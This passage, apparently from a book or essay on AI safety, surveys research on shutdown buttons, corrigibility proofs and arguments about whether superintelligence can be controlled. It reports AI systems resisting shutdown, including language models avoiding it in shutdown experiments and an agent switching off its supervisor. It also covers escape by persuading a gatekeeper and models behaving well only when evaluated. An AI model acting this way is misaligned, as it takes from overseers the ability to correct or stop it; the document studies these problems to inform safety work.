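| Wait for a human who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

If she errs with probability *e*, the average value of asking her is 0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e*. This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* = 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by acting without asking.

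If the human never errs, waiting is worth 4 points more than acting, because she prevents an average loss of 4 points (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for such a human, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide. If it is sure the action is worth 10, acting gives 10 and waiting gives 10(1 − *e*), where *e* is the probability that she decides wrongly. Waiting is therefore no better even when *e* = 0. If it is sure the action is worth −10, switching itself off gives 0 and waiting gives −10*e*. Her decision cannot change what the robot believes, so waiting only adds the risk that she makes a mistake.

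The robot's confidence also matters in less extreme cases. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, at least one half, and the human is wrong with probability *e*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. So when the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should ask only a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure has no reason to ask someone who errs 2 per cent of the time. This is a problem for controlling a superintelligence, because the better a system gets at predicting what people want, the less reason it has to wait for them.

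Sometimes that is appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. They also model human error more leniently than a fixed *e* would, assuming that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which actions were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty made the robot less useful, and that its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

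### Mistakes the robot does not know about

The game belongs to a broader framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and it assumes that the designers have correctly described what the robot is uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which a programmer has a 10 per cent chance of getting a plus or minus sign wrong. Half of the time, this error makes an action that loses the human 50 points look like the best one. An order to stop then gives the robot no information that would change its mind. The 5 per cent chance of losing 50 points is an average loss of 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the human could gain at best.

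If engineers hard-wire the robot to stop on command, the human can earn 0.9 points on average. But a robot that can avoid the situations where the button works will do so, and the human will again lose on average. Carey argued for a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, that would work even if the rest of the system contained large errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module, which requires solving the indifference problem. Carey still thought such a design quite feasible.

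Ordinary human error can end the robot's deference. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant called Rob deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of being misleading, Rob books without asking. This threshold is low, because people misspeak and sometimes deceive themselves about what they want.

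Neth argues that Rob is right not to ask Alice, who may well be wrong, only if Rob starts with sensible beliefs about her. Making a system uncertain about people's preferences was supposed to spare designers from writing those preferences down exactly, but now they have to write down the right beliefs about them, which is presumably just as hard.

The result also relies on I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a rational agent foreseeably worse off. Neth points out that this principle can fail for agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that are not certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Even an agent that always welcomes information may listen to Alice and then ignore her. With stronger assumptions, we can prove that an agent will defer, but fewer real systems are likely to satisfy them.

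Even a reliable human overseer may not be enough to make a machine defer to her if the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an AI assistant helping someone delete files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version its code works on. Her yes or no can't take account of what the assistant has seen, so it is sometimes best for both of them if the assistant runs the code without asking. A superintelligence would usually know much more than its overseers, so such differences in knowledge would probably be normal.

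Uncertainty is still useful despite these criticisms. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty alone does not guarantee that it will.

### What an obedient agent would have to give up

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in *The shutdown problem* (2024) which kinds of agent will interfere with their shutdown button. Thornley proved three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers.

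In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent does nothing, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent one and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. An agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to be shut down will try to cause one. The proof uses six conditions, most of them modest, such as planning one step ahead and preferring better chances of a better outcome. The agent must also not care about interfering in itself.

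The Second Theorem makes it difficult to solve the problem by building an agent that has no preference about the button. Suppose an agent discovers facts and always prefers more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. It could run for a short or a long time and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either case, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 4 in the short run to 2 in the long run. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36. In the other 30 or more, it will prefer either the longer run or the shorter one.

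The Third Theorem shows that patience can lead an agent to sacrifice results now to avoid being shut down later. Suppose an agent would rather find 5 facts today and 5 tomorrow than find 5 today and be shut down. If it is patient, it may also prefer 4 today and 8 tomorrow to 5 on both days. It then prefers 4 today and 8 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to keep running tomorrow. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up, and agents need patience to be useful.

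Thornley meant the theorems to guide designers, since an agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. A quick review found no condition whose removal would clearly help and would clearly leave the agent useful.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks, either because it cares about people's wishes or because the request is a sign that something is wrong. This is a reasonable reply for agents already fairly well disposed towards people. But Thornley wants an off button as protection in case alignment fails, and a badly aligned agent may not care about the request.

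### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own proposal is to drop completeness, the condition that an agent can rank any two options or regard them as exactly equal. Someone may be unable to choose between careers in law and music, and still be undecided after the law firm offers another £100 a year. If they had regarded the two careers as exactly equal, the extra £100 would have settled the choice. This kind of indecision, which small improvements do not resolve, is called a preferential gap.

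An agent could have such gaps between all runs of different lengths and still have ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. It would prefer 5 facts to 4 when both runs are long or both are short, but would have no preference between any long run and any short one. The Second Theorem would not apply to this agent because it assumes complete preferences.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tried to train agents of this kind in 2026, as Thorstad describes. Their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The training rewarded them for choosing at random between a short and a long game, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. The team measured neutrality by the entropy of the game lengths, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 1 for a fifty-fifty choice between two lengths and 0 for an agent that always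 picks the same one. The agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness.

Thorstad argues that an agent made neutral about how long it runs gives up a lot of performance. If the long game offers 100 coins and the short one offers 1, an ordinary agent takes the long game and collects 100. A neutral agent, which chooses each equally often, averages 50.5 but still counts as perfectly useful, because the measure compares it only with the best result for each length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Some loss is unavoidable with this approach, since it works by removing the agent's interest in extra time. How much would be lost in real work is still unknown, because collecting coins on a grid is a poor guide to it.

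### Making shutdown the goal, or the first priority

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, drop the requirement that a machine should not want to be shut down. They propose giving it shutdown as its goal, so that if it ever became able to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a similar design. The machine's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful. It sits inside a weak enclosure, which is inside a much stronger one, and the off button lies between the two. Any ability that would make the machine dangerous should also be enough for it to reach the button. For example, if unrestricted web access would be dangerous, the designers could set up a public web page that shuts the machine down as soon as it visits. Until the machine can shut itself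 down, it pursues its secondary goal of being helpful.

The main worry about a machine that wants to be shut down, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that it may threaten or manipulate people until they shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this is not so serious. Conitzer adds that the machine might change the world to make sure it stays off, and that if it keeps switching itself off, its operators may make the button harder to reach. He also worries that people could come to depend on a machine that one day works out how to shut itself down.

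Another approach keeps the ordinary goal but gives safety strict priority over it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities guarantees corrigibility in a version of the file-deletion game's model. The design penalises any first move that permanently removes future options, and it counts the off switch as working only if the machine would end up off when it waits and the human says no. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Nayebi's framework as lexicographic, meaning that a lower-ranked goal counts only when the options are tied on every higher-ranked one. The machine does not have to be uncertain about what people want.

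Giving goals a strict order of priority answers part of the complaint about the toaster, because no amount of success at the task can compensate for a breach of a higher-ranked goal. But Soares and colleagues had also warned against preserving shutdown "at all costs". A machine with that instruction might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that its shutdown button worked. Strict priorities make this danger worse unless the designers also define when the button is safe enough.

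### From an ideal agent to a trained network

These proofs apply to agents whose preferences someone has written down. Developers do not write preferences into a language model, and Neth accepts that nothing in its architecture obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. A proof of corrigibility shows that a system with certain preferences and beliefs will not interfere with its shutdown button, so developers who want to rely on the proof must first find out whether their network has them. Conitzer warns that training may produce a system that seems to pursue the intended goal whenever people evaluate it but behaves differently elsewhere.

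The pessimistic theorems have the same limitation. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect them to training by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Under that assumption, most of those reward functions favour avoiding shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad rejects the assumption because networks learn general features that carry over to new cases, as Belrose and Pope's adding network shows.

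In small artificial worlds, incentives can predict what trained networks do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reports an experiment in which a learning agent, the "child", could switch off its supervisor, the "mother". A calculation based on the incentives predicted that the child would do this if the reward for care was less than about 82 per cent of its own reward. When its own reward was set at 6, the child frequently switched the mother off in all five runs of each "STOP" version. In the "correction" versions, the probability that it did so rounded to zero. The reward for care would have to rise with the child's own reward to protect the mother.

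These theories are harder to apply to language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When told to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2 per cent of trials, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72 per cent. When told to put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4 still avoided it in 2 per cent of trials.

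A team at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions also explained how to shut down. This suggests that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. Thorstad adds that nothing serious was at stake in the task. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how a more capable system would behave if it had much to gain by staying on. A proof could cover that case, but only if someone could show that the system met the proof's assumptions. Cammarata's readings of single neurons are still far from showing whether a network has gaps in its preferences between long runs and short ones.

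## Could the control problem have no solution?

The theorems about shutdown buttons apply to particular kinds of agent, so a designer can hope to build another kind. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy starts from uncertainty but concludes that no design for a controllable superintelligence is possible. If he is right, leaving the problem for later is pointless, because there is no solution for later researchers to find.

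### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy tries to prove that none of the four kinds of control in his self-driving car example can guarantee both control and safety.

Under explicit control, a machine does exactly what people tell it. Yampolskiy imagines giving it the order "Disobey!" To obey, the machine would have to disobey, and if it disobeys, it is not under control. But a soldier given this order would be just as stuck, and his army would still control him in every sense that matters to it. Similarly, a car that ignores "Disobey!" but stops when the passenger says "stop" is under control. The paradox shows only that nothing can carry out every sentence that looks like an order.

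Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is more substantial. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that a distant, improved version of humanity might hold values that people now would find repellent, and might even decide that nobody should have children. A machine that served it would impose the wishes of hypothetical people on those alive today. This is a real difficulty, but designers need not extrapolate so far. Yampolskiy replies that an adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful. That seems wrong, because a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants can still help by knowing more medicine.

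He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of the argument in Daily Philosophy, he writes that humanity "can either be protected or respected, but not both." He illustrates the trade-off with two curves that show control falling and autonomy rising as a system's capability grows, but he does not derive either curve.

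Much of Yampolskiy's argument depends on demanding certainty. He holds that partial safety is no safety when a failure could end humanity. If a method of control has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Anyone who wants permanent control should therefore worry about small risks that never shrink. Still, people would have good reason to prefer this method to one that fails half the time, and Yampolskiy agrees that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. He tries to prove that the control problem is unsolved in the strongest sense, that no method can exist, but he proves this at most for perfect control.

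### Why no test can catch every harmful program

Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues published *Superintelligence cannot be contained* as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2021. They made the generous assumption that people had a flawless set of control strategies written in a precise programming language. Even then, people would need to know when a machine was about to do harm. They therefore asked whether a test could take any program and its input and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether running the program would harm anyone.

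They proved that there cannot:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I without any contact with the outside world and then does something harmful.
3. If T eventually stops, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches that step. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops.
4. A perfect test for harm would thus reveal whether T stops, whatever T and I are. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the perfect test cannot exist.

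For example, T might check the whole numbers one by one for an exception to some mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one. To classify HaltHarm as harmless, the test would have to establish that the conjecture is true, and do the same for every other conjecture of this kind.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct version of the argument. Suppose somebody publishes a test that is supposed to work on every AI. An opponent can write an AI that runs a copy of the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. Any such test will therefore be wrong about at least one AI.

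No general test can tell whether a program is harmful, and Rice's theorem extends this limit to almost any other property of what programs do. Alfonseca and his colleagues point out that no general test could tell whether a machine was superintelligent either. This is a difficulty for people who plan to start work on control once superintelligence is near, though they could still learn a good deal about a particular machine by studying it.

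### What the proof leaves possible

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a test that is right about every program. A cautious guard could block every program it couldn't prove safe within an hour. This would stop every harmful program, along with many harmless ones. Alfonseca and his colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they call a machine containable only if people can stop it when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. Many people would accept a less useful machine in return for a guard that never missed a dangerous action.

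Researchers can also prove things about a single program or a limited set of programs. Alfonseca and his colleagues illustrated the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general procedure can identify them, and in 2016 about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024 a group of volunteers, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

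Alfonseca and his colleagues considered proofs about particular programs. They thought these worked only for very restricted software, such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence could run any program and would take in the state of the whole world. But a machine that can run any program need not run every program it receives. Their result applies to a machine that would faithfully execute HaltHarm if given it, and a designer could try to build one that refused. The researchers also acknowledged that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and rarely have serious trouble, and that computability theory cannot settle whether superintelligence would be different.

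A newer argument in the same style has the same limitation. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue from the halting problem that perfect alignment of sufficiently general AI agents is unattainable, in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026). They suggest relying on a variety of AI systems that keep one another in check. Yampolskiy thinks several AIs would be harder to make safe than one. The team ran ten debates in which language models tried to change each other's opinions. These experiments don't show who is right, because none of the debaters could restrain another.

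### Proofs about 123 software libraries

A proof can cover more cases than anyone could test. Suppose a program copies a message into a space with room for 100 characters. If each character can take 256 values, there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible 100-character messages, too many to try. But if the program counts the characters as it copies them, starting from zero, and checks before each one that the count is below 100, that is enough to prove it can never write outside the space, whatever the message contains and however long it is.

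In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written proofs of this general kind, though much longer, for 123 open-source software libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news article, Claude turned existing tests into exact mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software can call a library, would not cause a crash under stated conditions. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing could easily miss it.

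A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude to get them right. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that this works even if the AI that writes a proof is unreliable, because the checker is a small program that people have verified. It rejects any invalid step, and the AI then has to try again.

These libraries are ordinary programs compiled for a general-purpose processor, so they are much less restricted than the train schedules that Alfonseca and his colleagues had in mind. The halting problem did not prevent the proofs, because Claude only had to prove particular facts about particular programs. Anthropic stressed that the proofs did not make the software free of bugs. Each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in its proof, and all the guarantees concern programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated version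 of Linux.

### Why "harmless" is harder to specify

Engineers can define exactly what counts as a memory error, because the rules of the processor and the operating system determine which parts of memory a program may use. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for harm, which happens outside the computer.

Suppose we define a harmless medical AI as one whose advice never leads to a death. An AI that recommends surgery breaks this rule whenever a patient dies during the operation, even if surgery was the patient's best chance. An AI that never recommends surgery also breaks it when patients die of conditions that a surgeon could have treated. A better rule might compare the risks, but proving that an AI follows it would require a mathematical description of the patient's body, the surgeon's skill and everything else that affects the result. No such description exists, and if somebody made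 one, an error in it would make the proof worthless even though its logic was valid.

The same problem already affects ordinary software. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that before an AI can verify an application, somebody has to specify how the application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. A test by Anthropic, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), gives some idea of how much the specification matters. The researchers asked a Claude model to find 21 known bugs by trying to argue that the code was correct. It found 8 when it had to infer from the code which rule the software should obey. It found all 21 when the researchers told it the rule, but nobody can yet state such a rule for "do no harm".

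Even with a good specification, people have to check that the proof is about the right thing. Anthropic's FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic does not promise that the system's paper, formally verified protocol and running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

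### Machines that must stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no test works for every possible AI, but conclude that people should build AI from parts they have already proved safe. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so it always finishes. Its makers could in principle check every possible input, though this would take far too long for any useful network.

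A method that takes less work is to add a judge, a program that examines each input and answer and approves or rejects the answer. If the judge rejects it, the system gives a default reply that the judge is known to accept. Every answer the system gives has therefore passed the judge, so the system is aligned by the judge's standard, regardless of how the network inside it works.

This guarantee can fail once the network becomes part of an agent that works in a loop, using each answer to decide what to do next. The loop may never end, and a judge that waits for the final result may never get one. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to be certain to stop. Its makers can simply limit the number of steps, or they can make running time increasingly expensive. In their example, a system that reaches a state *s* after time *t* receives

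*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − α*e*^(β*t*),

where *R* is the reward for reaching the state, and α and β set the size and growth of the penalty. If no reward is above 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per hour, the penalty exceeds every possible reward after about 46 hours. A limit on steps seems safer, because a penalty works only if the system really is trying to maximise *U*. Neither would be enough if the system could start a copy of itself with a fresh clock, which is why corrigibility also has to extend to any machines that a system builds.

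Melo and colleagues say that a machine that always stops is not necessarily aligned. It could do a great deal of harm in 46 hours. But they argue that if a machine always stops, people can in principle check whether it is aligned. This removes the obstacle that Alfonseca and colleagues found, but the judge still needs a definition of harm and the ability to recognise it. Somebody would have to write a judge that can follow the power-grid design that no engineer can. The problem is then unsolved in the mildest sense, which is that nobody has a method yet.

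The main lesson for people who favour deferral is that a proof is much easier when engineers design the system with the proof in mind. Those who build first and look for guarantees afterwards may face something close to an arbitrary program. Yampolskiy expects developers to build first. He estimated that about 100 researchers attended safety workshops at a machine learning conference with 10,000 participants. He calculated that even if they were ten times as productive as the others, there would be only about a 9 per cent chance that the first general AI came from people who had designed it for safety. His estimate is very rough, and he treats everyone else's systems as random programs. It also concerns what people will probably do, so it cannot show that a safe design is impossible.

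### Ashby's law

Yampolskiy draws another argument from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics. Ashby's law of requisite variety is roughly that a controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances. Suppose six things can go wrong, and any one response leads to a different result for each. A controller with six responses may be able to produce the same good result every time. With only two responses, it will produce at least three different results, however well it chooses. In general, the number of results is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

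A superintelligence could act in far more ways than people could prepare for, which suggests that people could not limit it to the results they want. Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant that the simplest fully successful controller must be a model of the system it controls. He argues that people cannot model a mind much greater than their own.

But the law doesn't require people to match everything a superintelligence can do. In the example, each response has a different result for each disturbance. Cutting the power, however, stops a computer whatever it was calculating, so an off switch is one response that works in an enormous number of situations. People would still have to match the number of ways the machine could get around the switch, such as Good's trick of choosing its own operators. If the machine never tried to get around it, they would need no further response.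 Ashby's law is therefore a good reason to doubt that capability control will be enough by itself, but a much weaker reason to doubt motivation selection.

Ashby also pointed out that a controller that reacts only to errors can never be perfect. A thermostat, for example, detects that a room is too cold only after the room has cooled a little. This delay hardly matters in a house, but if the first error could be fatal, people would need some way to foresee it.

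Yampolskiy quotes Ashby's comparison of his law to the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to forbid things such as perpetual motion but proved extremely valuable to engineers. No known law rules out every design for a controllable superintelligence the way the conservation of energy rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine, even if promising to keep a superintelligence safe for ever sounds a little like promising perpetual motion. Ashby's law supports the claim that nobody knows whether control is possible, and it gives some reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

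### Can the less intelligent control the more intelligent?

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues from logic alone that the problem has no solution. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any human. Controlling it would require limiting what it can do, and in Rudnick's view only someone at least as intelligent could do that. A human controller would therefore have to be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than any human, which is a contradiction.

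The argument depends on the premise that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick discusses a counterexample to the general idea, a fungus with little or no intelligence that takes over an ant's muscles and makes it climb a plant and bite into a leaf. He replies that his premise is only about superintelligences, which may be different in kind.

To support this, he compares control to a game of chess against AlphaZero, a program that no human can beat in a fair game. He also cites an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and talked to a human gatekeeper by text. Each gatekeeper would receive $10 for keeping him in, but Yudkowsky persuaded two in a row to let him out. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

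Yet even the best chess player cannot beat a beginner when playing with only a king. Intelligence matters less when the starting position is very unequal, and the makers of a superintelligence choose its starting position. They may choose badly, for example by connecting it to the internet and letting it run their factories, but they don't logically have to make that mistake.

The builders of a superintelligence also try to choose what it wants. Rudnick accepts that people might give a machine a goal before it became superintelligent and that the machine might keep it, or that a superintelligence might agree to limits. He calls control in both cases "insignificant", because the machine could change its mind or a cosmic ray could alter its memory. For him, significant control must last as long as the machine does. By this standard, nobody has significant control over an ordinary computer either,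 since cosmic rays can alter its memory too. Rudnick claims that the control problem is "unsolved" in the strongest sense, but his argument excludes the kind of solution that most researchers are looking for.

### Who has to prove what?

Nobody has proved that control is impossible, but Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved it possible either. He thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say the problem is solvable. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they spend resources on it. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks it disrespectful to human ingenuity to call a challenge unsolvable without looking at it closely and creatively.

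The burden of proof depends on what a person wants to do. A researcher who wants to look for a method of control doesn't need to prove in advance that there is one, because the research is a way to find out. A company that plans to build a superintelligence and expects a method to turn up later does need evidence that one will, because other people will suffer if it is wrong. Similarly, somebody who wants to sell a new medicine has to provide evidence that it is safe, and can't just say that nobody has proved it dangerous. Yampolskiy asks for too much, however, when he says that only a mathematical proof could definitively refute him. Most people would accept a working method with a well-understood and very small risk, even if it could not guarantee safety for ever.

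Yampolskiy agrees that people can fully control some AI. For example, a program that plays noughts and crosses is simple enough for engineers to verify completely. He also suggests that collections of powerful but narrow systems might be easier to control than a single general one. But he thinks AI stops being controllable somewhere between noughts and crosses and superintelligence, and he asks researchers to find that boundary. Until they do, a company that keeps building more capable systems could cross it without knowing.

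## Why might leaving control for later be dangerous?

If a company could unknowingly build AI that can't be controlled, it has to finish its research on control before that happens. Nobody knows how long that research would take or how much time is left. This uncertainty can equally be a reason to hurry, though people who favour waiting often treat it as a reason not to start yet.

### What a ten-year delay costs

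Suppose that control needs 15 years of research, and that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 30 years from now. Research that starts today ends in year 15. It is in time if the AI arrives during the last 15 of those 25 years, which has a probability of 15/25, or 60 per cent. Research that starts in ten years ends in year 25 and is in time only if the AI arrives in the last five years, a probability of 20 per cent. In general, if people start after *d* years and need *L* years,

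P(in time) = (30 − *d* − *L*)/25,

as long as *d* + *L* is between 5 and 30. Each year of delay costs 4 percentage points. There is also a 20 per cent chance that the AI arrives before the late starters have even begun.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | Start now | Start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 20% |
| Research takes 5 or 25 years, with equal probability | 60% | 30% |
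| Research takes 15 years now but only 8 if it starts in ten years | 60% | 48% |
| Research takes 15 years now but only 5 if it starts in ten years | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone knows the AI will arrive in year 30 | 100% | 100% |
| The AI arrives in year 12 | 0% | 0% |

The danger of waiting depends partly on the assumption that nobody knows when superintelligent AI will arrive. If everyone knew it would arrive in year 30, they could wait until year 15 and lose nothing. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, lists "treating 'we don't know' as permission to carry on as usual" as one of the mistakes.

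The other assumption is that research goes no faster later. Hanson would reject it, and Ord once thought specific research might be worth ten times as much if done later. If all research became ten times as fast after ten years, the late starters would need only a year and a half and would have a 74 per cent chance of finishing in time. But people who started now could use the same faster methods. After ten years they would have five years of work left, which they would finish in six months, giving them a 78 per cent chance of being in time. The delay then reduces the chance of finishing in time by 4 percentage points instead of 40. The reduction is much larger if the work has what Ord called serial depth, because better tools speed up research less when each stage has to wait for the previous one.

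Starting early is better in both cases because the model leaves out the resources that early work takes, which were Hanson's main concern. The model also assumes that people have no control over when AI arrives, although developers decide when to build it.

### Moonshine

Waiting to start research on control until powerful AI is near will work only if people see it coming early enough to finish the research. Stuart Russell has used the history of nuclear physics to argue that experts may not see it that early.

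In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that anyone who spoke of using atomic energy was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day. That afternoon, he realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, these could split further atoms in a chain reaction. Russell concludes that the idea that makes something possible can come within hours of an authority declaring it impossible.

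Rutherford's full statement was more careful than the word "moonshine" suggests. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as limiting it to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", and with those limits it was true. He had also long known about the danger. In 1904 he wrote that atoms contained an enormous store of energy, and in 1916 he hoped that nobody would learn to release it until people had learned to live in peace. Rutherford therefore resembles an AI researcher who accepts that superintelligence would be dangerous but sees no way to build it yet.

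The physicists of 1939 more closely resemble people who leave AI control for later. Six years before the United States bombed Hiroshima, they knew that uranium atoms could split, and newspapers were discussing a bomb. Yet Badash and colleagues found that most nuclear physicists thought the application too distant to examine carefully, and assumed that if anyone made a weapon, it would be the next generation.

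*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about chain reactions. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, he said he meant that there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent was not remote. Fermi went on to build the first reactor himself, but his estimate was not necessarily bad, since things with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. It would have been a mistake, though, to treat 10 per cent as zero when the result might be a bomb.

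These stories come from cases where the sceptics were wrong. In 1922 the chemist F. W. Aston, whom Badash and colleagues also quote, calculated that fusing the hydrogen in a pint of water would drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. He was right about the energy, but a century later no ship runs on fusion. I. J. Good's 1978 guess at when a machine could design its own successor was also far too early. So the history of fission cannot show that dangerous AI is near, only that a leading expert's failure to see how to build something is weak evidence that nobody will build it soon.

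The history also suggests how much warning people get. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, a chain reaction worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942. That was nine years after Szilard's idea, but less than four after the discovery of fission, which first gave most physicists reason to take the idea seriously. Neither interval would be long enough for a 15-year research programme. Early work was of some value, even with only one person doing it. The historian Spencer Weart writes that Szilard was uniquely qualified to face the problems of nuclear energy and secrecy because he alone had been concentrating on them for over five years.

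### Smoke without an alarm

In the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued against waiting for clear signs before starting work on control, an approach that might avoid the need for forecasts. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If three students each had an independent 75 per cent chance of reacting, all three would sit still less than 2 per cent of the time. Evidently, each student took the others' calm as a sign that there was no emergency.

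A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected plenty of warning signs from AI but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people could always argue about what each new achievement meant.

He also doubted that researchers' confidence came from any model of progress. At a conference where several famous researchers agreed that human-level AI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One said that AI would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, the kind of question that Etzioni's voice assistant had failed on. Within months a new method reached about 70 per cent. The forecast still held, but by a much smaller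 margin than the speaker must have expected.

In a survey, 352 researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the question was about every occupation instead, they gave even odds within 121 years. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the 77-year difference came from the wording.

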